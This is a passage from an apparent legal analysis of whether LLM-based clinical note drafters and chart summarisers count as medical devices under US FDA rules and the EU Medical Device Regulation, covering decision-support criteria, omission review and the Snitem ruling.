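Covington took this as a sign that the FDA is open to AI in documentation, but found the agency's view of the full range of tools unclear. That seems right, because the example combines a summary with a diagnosis and so doesn't show how the FDA would treat a summary alone or a note drafted from a conversation. Covington also noted that the guidance does not directly address generative AI, and listed AI-written referral letters among the products whose status is unclear.

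### A planned revision and the remaining uncertainty

The *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, another guidance document, could have cleared this up. It gives examples of software that is not a device and of software for which the FDA uses enforcement discretion. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included a new draft of this policy, without "Mobile Medical Applications" in the title, among the priorities of the FDA's device centre. The centre had given the revision a lower priority the year before, according to MedTech Dive.

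The fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. The centre's log of new documents, FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), lists no such draft between 28 May and 24 September. A draft would not replace the existing policy until the FDA finalised it. The revision is part of a larger effort to reduce and clarify the agency's guidance. According to Nixon Peabody's *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026), FDA commissioner Martin Makary counted 27 guidance documents on software and digital health in January 2026, "some overlapping and some unclear", and promised to cut the number by half or more.

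After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* advised companies to reconsider any earlier conclusion that their tools were outside the agency's jurisdiction, and named clinical documentation as an area that needed particular attention. However, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the discussion paper is relevant only to functions that already meet the device definition. On that reading, the discussion paper is a reason to recheck a scribe's status, but it doesn't change the test.

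Companies also disagree about simpler software. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) describes remote monitoring products that collect patients' readings for a clinician without analysing them or raising alerts. Makers of nearly identical products may reach opposite conclusions about whether the data exclusion applies. The firm also warns that adding features that predict risk or suggest a diagnosis can turn such a product into a device. Scribe makers are also tempted to add these features, since the model they use can already predict risk and suggest diagnoses.

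Hospitals also want clearer answers. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, asked the FDA for more examples of AI applications that are and are not devices. The association was responding to the FDA's July 2026 request for evidence about the safety of excluded software, which the agency needs for a report due every two years. The 2026 edition was not yet on the FDA's *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions* (2026) page on 2 December.

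That evidence will probably be incomplete, because nobody has to report adverse events from non-device software. The FDA acknowledged in 2024 that its reports may therefore understate these events. For administrative software, it had found only one new report, about a radiology system that failed to send an examination for scheduling. The FDA might never learn of a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note if the software that drafted it is not a device.

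### The note drafter and the chart summariser

If the note drafter only transcribes a visit and arranges what people said, it probably doesn't meet the basic device definition and needs no exclusion. If the FDA disagreed, the records exclusion would be the maker's best defence, because the clinician reviews every note and the maker doesn't intend the software to interpret anything for diagnosis or treatment. If the software isn't certified, the maker would also need the FDA's enforcement discretion. The administrative exclusion is a useful second argument, but it depends on a broad reading of paragraph (A) and on the signal that Covington reported.

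Each added feature needs separate analysis. If the note-drafting software also proposes billing codes, the administrative exclusion covers that function. A panel of suggested diagnoses would fall outside all three exclusions, but adding it wouldn't make the transcription function a device.

The chart summariser has a weaker case for exclusion. If it lists recent entries under fixed headings, each with a link to the original, it comes close to just displaying the chart. If it repeats a cardiologist's statement that a heart valve is severely narrowed, it passes on an existing finding. But if it works out from the measurements in an ultrasound report that the narrowing is severe, it is interpreting device data, which paragraph (D) doesn't allow. An LLM may do either when told to summarise the same chart, and the clinician may not be able to tell which it did.

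The maker could restrict the summariser to quoting and sorting, but that would make it much less useful. Otherwise, the exclusion for decision support is more promising. It lets software analyse medical information for a health professional, provided the professional can independently review the basis for any recommendation.

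## The US test for decision support, applied to language models

Paragraph (E) of section 520(o)(1) contains the exclusion for clinical decision support (CDS). To qualify, a function has to meet four criteria, which the FDA numbers in this order:

1. **Signals.** The maker doesn't intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
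2. **Information.** The software's purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendations.** It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. **Review.** It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the maker doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

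The FDA calls a function that meets all four criteria "non-device CDS" (clinical decision support). This exclusion doesn't cover a function that fails any of the four, or software that meets the statutory criteria for Class III, the highest US risk class.

### How the FDA's reading changed

The criteria have stayed the same since 2016, but the FDA has changed how it interprets them. It published drafts of its guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics of that version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. In February 2023 the CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw it, partly because it differed so much from the draft the public had commented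 on. The National Law Review reports that the agency rejected the petition in January 2025, then loosened some of the same rules a year later.

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 without a public comment period. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for such substantial changes. The FDA reissued the document on 29 January with a minor correction that did not change the policy. The 6 January version had moved the discussion of time-critical decisions from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion but had left behind a stray reference, which the reissue deleted.

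### What the software may read

Most documentation tools work from text, so they usually meet the signals criterion. The FDA treats a radiologist's report as medical information even though the scan it describes is a medical image. The frequency of measurements also matters. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate visits generally aren't a pattern by themselves.

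The FDA acknowledges that measurements fall on a continuum from single to continuous, and its examples are not easy to reconcile. Software can qualify as non-device CDS if it interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel (a set of routine blood tests) and suggests several suitable intravenous fluids. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's repeated troponin tests can't qualify, because the FDA regards those results as a pattern. A patient's chart may contain both sets of results, and an LLM summarising the chart would read both.

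An ambient scribe works from sound, so its maker also has to consider whether it acquires a signal. The FDA describes a signal acquisition system as one that measures a parameter of the body for a medical purpose. A scribe that uses a recording only to work out which words people said probably doesn't do that. But at a town hall on 11 March 2026, the FDA said that software that analyses the characteristics of a person's voice to make recommendations about mental illness would probably fail both the signals and the information criteria. If a scribe also checked the patient's tone of voice for depression, that feature would probably be a device, even though it used the same recording as the note.

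The information criterion used to depend on whether clinicians would normally discuss the information in a clinical conversation, but Gonzalez and Newberger found the scope of that test unclear. Under the 2026 reading, other information can also qualify if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to patient care and clinicians can understand it in context. The FDA means sources that reflect knowledge and practices widely accepted in medicine or science and supported by evidence. Its main examples are peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, textbooks and authoritative consensus documents.

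This standard suits software with a fixed library of guidelines better than it suits an LLM. An LLM's answers depend partly on patterns learned from text of uneven quality, and its maker may be unable to say where a particular recommendation came from. The maker has a much better case for meeting the standard if the software first retrieves the relevant guideline, bases its answer on it and shows it to the clinician. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't address tools that rely on proprietary algorithms or emerging evidence.

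### Lists, single answers and enforcement discretion

The recommendation criterion requires the user to be a health care professional. The FDA counts nurses, pharmacists, therapists and others with a licence, registration or certification to provide care. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers does not meet the criterion, although the FDA may have other policies under which it chooses not to regulate some of it.

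The software must also leave the decision to the professional. It may offer a list of diagnoses or treatments, ranked or unranked, or a list of possible next steps after a visit, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". In 2022 the FDA took this to mean that software was a device if it gave one answer instead of a list, or if it gave a patient's risk score for a specific disease. Covington points out that developers seemed to need a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate.

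The FDA has kept the rule against specific outputs but added an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other three criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another is software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. At the town hall, the FDA confirmed that a single risk score can also qualify for this exception.

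These functions are still devices. They fail the recommendation criterion, so the statute doesn't exclude them, and the FDA has chosen not to act. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes software with a single recommendation as potentially non-device CDS, but the FDA's text doesn't support that. Gonzalez and Newberger wonder why the agency didn't read the criterion more broadly, and observe that its approach leaves it free to withdraw the exception.

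The exception is awkward to apply to an LLM. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should determine that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. In one of the agency's examples, software offers several possible diagnoses for some patients and just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. An LLM could work this way, but its output wouldn't fit the policy if it gave a single confident diagnosis for a patient when a careful doctor would consider three. A maker would need evidence of how often this happens, and the FDA hasn't said what rate is acceptable.

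### The radiology summary and its regulated variants

The example in the FDA's guidance closest to an LLM documentation tool is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis. The software takes only text as input, so it meets the signals criterion, and the findings and the clinical guidelines it relies on are both medical information. The specific diagnosis is the only feature that conflicts with the test, and the exception for single recommendations covers it.

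Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who says the FDA would have regulated this software under the 2022 version of the guidance. He thinks the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases", but warns that a model could make a wrong recommendation that the professional doesn't catch.

The FDA would still regulate two variants of the same software. The first reads the radiologist's report of a lung nodule and also measures the nodule on the scan. It fails the signals criterion because it analyses a medical image. The second reads only the report but bases its diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. According to the FDA's town hall slides, it fails the information criterion.

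The variant with unverifiable information is the greater risk for a maker that uses an LLM. It is easy to keep scans away from a text model, but harder to ensure that every diagnosis comes from the guideline and not from something else in the model's training data, especially since the two summaries could look the same.

The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that meet the recommendation criterion. If the radiology software only summarized the findings and met the other criteria, the statute could exclude it from the definition of a device. Adding one sentence with a specific diagnosis would make it depend on the FDA's enforcement discretion instead.

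The FDA reads the criterion about recommendations to include patient-specific information that informs a health care decision. This probably explains why summaries are on the list even though they recommend nothing.

### Reviewing the basis for a recommendation

The FDA recommends that, to meet the review criterion, the maker explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and indicate whether any expected information was missing. Gonzalez and Newberger considered the disclosures recommended in the 2022 guidance virtually impossible to provide. They welcome the 2026 version, in which the FDA accepts a summary of the general approach and advises makers to begin with the information that matters most for the decision. Makers may also use other methods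 that enable independent review.

In one example, software analyses a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the decision it supports isn't urgent. The FDA still considers it a device because the clinician can't tell what information the software took from the record, whether its results apply to other patients, or which variables most influenced the list.

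An LLM tool could fail for the same reasons. The model can write an explanation when asked, but a convincing explanation may not accurately describe what produced the answer.

In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the independent review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its recommendations. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can benefit from enforcement discretion, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Sepsis alerts also fail partly because of urgency.

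At the town hall, the FDA said that a recommendation about harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail the test, and that software used in acute or intensive care isn't automatically a device. The FDA thereby ruled out a simple time limit but didn't explain when a decision becomes time-critical, a gap that Covington had criticised in January.

The FDA is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on suggestions from an automated system. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. Cooley criticises the agency for supporting this concern with only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer medical evidence also supports the concern.

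The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

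These figures don't measure how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice, since the researchers planted many wrong suggestions and used no real AI product. But many of the radiologists followed bad advice even while looking at the mammograms themselves, which is a problem for a legal test that depends on the opportunity to review the evidence.

### What the FDA has said about LLMs

The January guidance contains almost nothing about AI, although FDA commissioner Martin Makary presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger write that it doesn't specifically mention AI, and Covington calls it "silent on AI". However, the phrase "AI/ML techniques" appears in parentheses, as an example of a method that a maker might describe to users. Covington's more important criticism is that the FDA doesn't explain how AI products can meet the four criteria, or how it will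 regulate newer products such as medical chatbots for clinicians and AI-generated prescription renewals.

When asked at the town hall how the review criterion relates to LLMs, the FDA's Aneesh Deoras said that a function using one may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations. So the FDA doesn't regard LLMs as inherently too opaque for the exclusion, but the answer otherwise mostly repeats the statute.

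Deoras also said that the FDA doesn't specifically recommend any usability testing to show that a product meets the criterion, although it may ask about such testing if it has doubts. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covers only products that are already devices, so makers have to work out for themselves what counts as sufficient review of an LLM's output.

### Can source links reveal an omission?

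A common way to make a generated summary reviewable is to link its statements to their sources, as Duke's Scout does. If a summary lists an allergy to penicillin, the clinician can open the original entry and check it. But if the summary omits the allergy, there is no link to open. The clinician would have to search the record to find the allergy, and avoiding that search is the main reason to use a summary.

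Links to sources are of limited help even for checking statements that a summary includes. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes that the citations in tools such as ChatGPT and NotebookLM don't show readers which parts of a summary are most likely to be wrong. Readers must also judge whether the cited passage supports the statement.

More detailed links to sources may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used an interface that compared individual claims in an LLM's answers with evidence from the source documents. They trusted the answers less than with ordinary citations, but edited the text in much the same way. They weren't clinicians, and the interface was slow and complex. But time pressure also discouraged them from checking, and clinicians face that too.

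Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors. The physicians caught only roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. People therefore don't seem to have the particular weakness with omissions that Fox and colleagues found in AI reviewers.

Seeing the source alongside the summary may help clinicians find omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which clinicians who could compare the two found 50.4% of omissions. They also tested a system in which a second AI model scores each source sentence for its importance and for how well the summary covers it. The system then highlights sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary.

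With this help, coverage of omissions during review rose to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%, so much of the improvement came from the highlighting itself.

Highlighting is less practical for long records. Bedi and colleagues set their system to leave, on average, no more than 15% of omissions unhighlighted. It highlighted 29% of the source sentences in conversations between doctors and patients, but 62% and 66% in two collections of longer hospital records. A clinician who has to reread nearly two-thirds of a chart gains little from the summary, so this method looks much more useful for the note drafter than for the chart summariser.

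Fox and colleagues improved automated checking by having a model list the facts in a transcript and then look for each one in the note. In their test set, this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. On real notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which earlier checks had found no errors. Some of the latter flags may have been real omissions that the earlier checks missed. In the test set, the method did not work when a note lost the main statement of a fact but still mentioned it elsewhere.

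Clinicians leave things out of their own summaries too. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated records from British general practice and found that GPT-4's summaries were less likely than clinicians' to omit important information. The clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a record before summarising it, which is most of a standard ten-minute appointment. Doctors therefore can't realistically be expected to check every summary against the full record.

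Some omissions are also harmless. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft, which suggests that the omitted items were not very important. The drafts also contained one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

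These results are a good reason to use AI summaries but a weaker reason to exclude them from device law. The review criterion depends on whether a professional can examine the basis for a recommendation, and software doesn't meet it merely by omitting less information than a person would.

Whether the criterion covers omissions is debatable. On a narrow reading, the basis for a summary is the material the software used, so links to that material satisfy the criterion. The statute's wording supports this reading, because it refers to what the maker intends the software to enable, not to how many errors clinicians catch. The FDA's recommendations support a broader reading. The agency wants the software's recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", and its definition of automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

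Links alone are therefore a risky basis for claiming the exclusion. A maker would have a stronger case if the software also listed which documents it had and had not read, and if the maker had tested whether clinicians notice missing facts. The early Epic summariser that Kahl and colleagues tested covered just two notes for some patients, and a clinician would need to know that to judge the summary properly.

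### Applying the criteria to the note drafter and chart summariser

The table shows how the FDA's reading applies to several versions of the two products, assuming that no other exclusion covers the function and that the function meets every criterion not mentioned.

| Function | Difficulty | Likely US status |
|---|---|---|
| Note drafter lists possible diagnoses and the statements that support each | None, if the doctor can review the basis | Not a device |
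| Note drafter names one diagnosis, and only one is clinically appropriate | Recommendations | Device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the requirements |
| Note drafter names one diagnosis when several are plausible | Recommendations | Regulated device |
| Note drafter detects signs of depression in the patient's voice | Signals and information | Regulated device |
| Chart summariser condenses old notes, with links | Review, because of omissions | Probably not a device |
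| Chart summariser interprets readings from a continuous glucose monitor | Signals and information | Regulated device |
| Chart summariser recommends emergency treatment | Review, because of urgency | Regulated device |

The note drafter needs this exclusion only if it does more than record the visit. If its maker adds a panel of possible diagnoses, the drafter should easily meet the information criterion, since the FDA's definition of medical information includes what professionals and patients discuss when making a clinical decision. The review criterion is also easier to meet than for a chart summary, because the doctor took part in the conversation and may notice a missing symptom.

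The note drafter might also write instructions for the patient. If the doctor reviews them before handing them over, the software supports a professional, much like the FDA's example of software that helps assemble discharge papers. If the software sends treatment recommendations directly to the patient, it fails the recommendation criterion.

The chart summariser can repeat what a radiologist or cardiologist has written without failing the signals criterion. It is more likely to fail the review criterion, because the clinician may never have met the patient or read the record. A clinician using a summary for a routine appointment next week has time to open the sources and look for gaps. If the maker promotes the same summariser for deciding how to treat patients as they arrive in an emergency department, the maker undermines its claim that clinicians can independently review the basis for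 the output.

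## The EU test for whether record software is a medical device

The MDR has no list of excluded software functions like the one in US law, and no exclusion for advice that a professional can review independently. Record software is a device in the EU if it meets the general definition in Article 2(1). That definition covers instruments, appliances, software and other articles whose manufacturer intends them for one or more specific medical purposes in human beings. Three groups of purposes matter here:

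- diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease
- diagnosis, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of an injury or disability, or compensation for it
- investigation, replacement or modification of the anatomy or of a process or state of the body

The list of medical purposes in the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) includes prediction and prognosis but not writing or storing records. The directive that the MDR replaced didn't mention prediction or prognosis, so the current law is more explicit about software that estimates a patient's future risk. Recital 19 of the MDR, part of the introductory text that explains the law, adds that general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in health care.

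### The steps in the EU guidance

MDCG 2019-11, the EU guidance on software, breaks this definition down into steps. The current version, the MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), sets out five questions:

1. Is the product software?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, does it drive or influence the use of one, or is it on the MDR's list of regulated products without a medical purpose?
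3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, communicate, simply search or losslessly compress it?
4. Is the action for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does the software have a medical purpose of its own?

A "yes" to the second question brings the software under device law directly. Otherwise the answers to all the other questions must be "yes".

The first two questions are easy to answer for documentation tools. They are software, which the MDCG defines as "a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data", and its examples of input include speech and electronic health records. A scribe or summariser that works on its own doesn't control a medical device or help a particular one to function.

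The third question is harder because it depends on what counts as a simple search. The MDCG uses the term for retrieving information as a library catalogue does, for example by matching records to labels such as a date or document type. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), the original version, gave only this definition. The revision adds that a search is no longer simple if it contributes to achieving a medical purpose, and gives searches that use natural language processing as an example. A request for all cardiology letters since January is probably a simple search, but a request for signs of heart failure that nobody has followed up probably isn't. A maker now has to decide whether the purpose is medical before it can tell whether the search is simple, which partly merges the third question with the fifth.

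The fourth question excludes software that only aggregates data about populations, offers generic treatment pathways or serves epidemiological studies and registers. This exclusion matters most for tools that label groups of patients for research. The fifth question refers back to the purposes in Article 2(1), so Blatti calls it a "non-definition", but it decides most of the difficult cases. Software that processes, analyses, interprets, calculates, creates or modifies medical information may be a device if it creates or modifies that information for a medical purpose. The MDCG added "interpret" and "calculate" to this list in 2025. It still includes invoicing, data parsing and word processing among its examples of non-medical tasks.

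As with the US exclusions, the software's reliability doesn't affect whether it is a device. The MDCG states that the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, is not a criterion.

The steps also leave plenty of room for judgement. According to *Software*, a page from the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, deciding whether software is a device almost always requires a case-by-case assessment.

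### The prescribing software in *Snitem and Philips France*

The leading court case on these questions concerned a program that Philips sold to intensive care and anaesthesia departments. The program warned doctors about contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, according to Mondaq's *Advocate General Endorses MEDDEV Guidance on Classification of Software Programmes*. It already had a CE mark as a medical device, but a French decree of November 2014 also required software that helped doctors prescribe to have a national certificate. The criteria covered safety as well as matters such as the cost of treatment and prescribing drugs by generic name.

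Philips France and Snitem, an association of medical device companies, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the relevant parts of the decree. They argued that France could not create further obstacles for products with a CE mark. That argument worked only if the software was a device, so the Conseil d'État referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. Minssen, Mimler and Mak, in *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*, treat the ruling as the Court of Justice's first on stand-alone software.

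The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) held that software is a medical device if it compares a patient's own data with the drugs a doctor is considering, in order to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. Such software has a specifically medical purpose, even if it doesn't act directly on the body. The court reasoned that lawmakers had focused on what software is for, not on how its effects reach the patient, and that requiring direct action would exclude much of the software they had meant to include.

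The judges also said that use in a medical context is not enough to make software a medical device, and that software is not a device if its sole purpose is to archive, collect and transmit data. They gave the examples of a program that stores patient data and shows the doctor only the name of a drug's generic equivalent, and one that displays the contraindications in the drug manufacturer's instructions. Software can therefore show a doctor that a drug is unsuitable for people with kidney disease without being a device, but it is a device if its purpose is to determine that a particular patient has kidney disease and shouldn't take the drug.

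An LLM can easily do more than repeat the record. A chart summary that lists warfarin and ibuprofen among a patient's medicines only repeats it, but if the maker designed the summariser to add that the combination increases the risk of bleeding, the summariser does the same job as Philips's program.

The court interpreted the old directive, but its reasoning should still apply under the MDR because Recital 19 is very similar to the passage on software that the court relied on.

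### Record systems and their modules

The court also held that when software combines medical and non-medical modules, only those that meet the definition of a device need a CE mark. The manufacturer has to identify those modules. Once a device has the mark, a country can't require another certificate for the same function before the device goes on sale.

The MDCG applies this approach to electronic health record systems. A system that only replaces paper files is not a device, but a module inside it can be, for example if it interprets heart tracings, flags possible drug interactions or suggests different doses for patients with kidney impairment. The guidance treats intensive care record systems the same way and describes their regulated modules as those intended to provide "additional information that contributes to diagnosis, therapy and follow-up".

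Decision support software counts as a medical device in the EU whenever it combines general medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment for that patient. This includes a panel of possible diagnoses that would not count as a device in the United States.

Dividing a product into modules resembles the US practice of judging each software function separately, but the revised EU guidance limits how far a maker can isolate the regulated part. If the medical function needs a non-medical one to work, the maker has to include the non-medical function when assessing safety and performance. For example, the note drafter might have a diagnosis panel that uses the transcript. Transcription has no medical purpose by itself, but if the software transcribes "no chest pain" as "chest pain", the panel may suggest the wrong disease. The maker would therefore have to show that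 the transcription is accurate enough for the panel.

The same problem arises when one company's diagnostic module runs inside another company's record system. Even if the record system is not a device, the module's maker must assess the screens through which clinicians use the module and tell users exactly which components are medical devices.

### Separate duties for record systems

Separate rules will soon apply to record systems, whether or not any part of them is a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, a common framework for accessing and exchanging health data across the Union. The regulation starts to apply on 26 March 2027, according to the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*. Hospitals that build their own record systems must also comply, but they have longer to do so.

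Makers of record systems will have to assess for themselves whether two components meet common requirements. One component exchanges data in a European format and the other keeps logs. Makers then put a CE mark in the accompanying documents and, where applicable, on the packaging.

The CE mark on a record system could confuse hospitals, because it may mean only that the system exchanges and logs data properly. The mark is not evidence that anyone has assessed an AI summary inside the system as a medical device. The MDCG's revised guidance partly addresses this by requiring makers to explain which components have a CE mark and under which law.

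Recital 42 of the new regulation confirms that some components of record systems may also be medical devices, which need certification under the MDR. The maker of such a device has to meet the new interoperability requirements only if it claims the device is interoperable with a record system. A scribe company that makes this claim could therefore have duties under both laws.

Recital 38 excludes general-purpose software, such as a word processor that a doctor uses to write reports for the record, from the rules for record systems. A scribe designed for medical consultations probably wouldn't be excluded, since it is hard to describe as general-purpose. Even an excluded product could still be a medical device, because the exclusion applies only to the rules for record systems.

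Unlike US certification, the EU scheme is compulsory, and complying with it doesn't help to exempt software from device law.

### Blatti's argument that documentation is part of diagnosis

The prescribing case did not involve software that writes or summarizes records without suggesting a diagnosis, and the guidance has no example of an LLM that does this. Blatti argues that LLM documentation tools should generally count as devices, although he would assess each product separately. He acknowledges that earlier scholars of these tools tended to disagree.

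Blatti answers the third question in the guidance by looking at how the software filters out noise, converts the sound into numbers and predicts the text. He concludes that this processing goes well beyond storage, communication or simple search.

His conclusion seems right for summaries, but the internal processing is a poor reason for it. A mobile phone also turns a voice into numbers and filters out noise, yet its function is communication. The MDCG lists speech-to-text systems among the communication systems that are normally not medical devices.

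It helps to compare the software's input with its output. Lossless compression, which the guidance excludes, lets the user recover the original exactly, but nobody can recover ten years of notes from a one-page summary, because the software has left material out and reworded the rest. Software that drafts a structured note from a conversation also selects and rewords, while software that transcribes it word for word does not.

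On the fourth question, Blatti equates "benefit" with the MDR's defined term "clinical benefit", which includes a positive impact on patient management. He argues that documentation tools provide this benefit by helping doctors manage their patients. But the MDR's definition also includes a positive impact on public health, while the guidance excludes software intended only for epidemiological studies. The MDCG therefore probably meant to ask only whether the software serves the care of particular patients or produces general knowledge. Software that writes visit notes or chart summaries should pass on either reading.

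Most of the disagreement is about the fifth question. Blatti points out that "diagnosis" can mean either the doctor's final judgement or the whole process that leads to it. Device law covers MRI scanners, even though a doctor makes the judgement from the images they produce. He infers that the MDR's reference to diagnosis must include the whole process, starting with the patient's history. A scribe contributes to that process by recording the history, and a summariser does so later by removing irrelevant information.

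The scanner example shows that a device doesn't have to deliver the final diagnosis, but not that everything a doctor uses while making a diagnosis has a diagnostic purpose. A scanner produces new information about the body, whereas scribe software records what the patient tells the doctor while the doctor takes the history.

The best case against Blatti builds on this difference. The Court of Justice requires a specifically medical purpose, and a documentation tool's purpose is to produce a usable record with less work. Doctors may later use that record to make a diagnosis, but they do the same with paper files, and a record system that only replaces those files is not a device. The court's 2026 judgment on hospital wristbands, issued after Blatti's article, also supports this view. Giving the right treatment depends on identifying the right patient, but the court did not regard identification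 as a medical function. By analogy, helping a doctor keep good notes is not itself diagnosis, even when the diagnosis depends on those notes.

Blatti's reading wouldn't turn every filing system into a device, because software that only stores data fails the third question. But word processing changes data, and the MDCG still treats it as non-medical. If taking part in the diagnostic process were enough to make software a device, it would be hard to explain why a word processor designed for writing patient histories should be classified differently from an AI scribe.

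The case against Blatti is weaker for summaries. It suggests that a device has to add information, but the MDCG's examples include software that supports decisions by increasing the contrast of a finding on an image. This software only makes an existing finding easier to see. A summariser that moves last year's high blood sugar result to the top of the page does much the same with text. If its maker intends that choice to help the doctor reach a diagnosis, Blatti's conclusion looks persuasive.

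His argument also applies well to some software that takes a history itself. He mentions systems that question patients about their medical past without a doctor or assistant present. Such software does part of the diagnosis if it chooses each question based on the symptoms reported so far, but it is closer to a paper form if it asks everyone the same questions and passes on the answers.

Blatti also suggests that the Commission could clarify the matter by adding medical LLMs to Annex XVI, the MDR's list of regulated products without a medical purpose, which now includes certain contact lenses and tattoo-removal equipment. The suggestion fits awkwardly with his main argument, since a product with a medical purpose doesn't need to be on the list. But listing these tools would let authorities regulate them even if they rejected his reading of "diagnosis". He accepts that treating the tools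 as devices could severely hold back the market, and asks the MDCG to take a position.

### Applying the steps to the note drafter and chart summariser

The table applies the five questions to the basic versions of the two products, without diagnostic features.

| Question | Note drafter | Chart summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Is it software? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it an accessory, does it influence a device, or is it on the Annex XVI list? | No | No |
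| Does it go beyond storage, communication and simple search? | Yes, if it drafts a note and doesn't just transcribe | Yes |
| Does it benefit individual patients? | Probably | Probably |
| Does it have a medical purpose? | Probably not | Depends on what the maker intends it to select, and why |

The note drafter's maker can point out that the MDCG doesn't treat systems intended only to transfer, store, convert, format or archive data as devices. Arranging a patient's words under the usual headings is fairly close to formatting, but deciding which words to leave out is not. The argument is therefore strongest if the instructions tell the software to keep everything clinically relevant that either person said and to add nothing, though deciding what is clinically relevant still requires some judgement. The note drafter is probably outside the MDR, but an authority that accepted Blatti's view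 could reasonably disagree.

Adding a diagnostic module to record software would make that module a medical device. For example, the MDCG classes an extension that adds dementia detection to an ordinary voice recording system as medical device software. A module that analysed consultation audio for signs of dementia would be a device for the same reason.

The chart summariser's status depends more on its design and wording. As in the United States, a plain list of recent entries is the easiest version to keep outside device law. The status of software that writes a general summary to save reading time is unsettled. Its maker could compare it to laboratory software that plots results over time or converts their units. The MDCG doesn't regard that software as a device under the separate regulation for diagnostic tests on samples, because the results can be read and understood without it. A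 patient's chart can also be read without a summary, but a doctor with a ten-minute appointment may see only what the summariser selected.

If a maker says its summariser brings out the findings most relevant to the patient's current symptoms, the summariser is probably a device, because it changes how the record presents information in order to help with diagnosis. To keep it outside the MDR, the maker would have to both drop that claim and design the software to select information by neutral criteria, such as date or document type.

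A maker that decides its summariser is a device also has to determine the product's risk class under Rule 11.

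## How EU Rule 11 sets the risk class and what follows from it

Once a maker accepts that its record software is a medical device, the risk class determines whether anyone outside the company has to examine the software before it goes on sale. For software, the class depends mainly on Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR, which has three parts:

- **Information for decisions.** Software is in Class IIa if its maker intends it to provide information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
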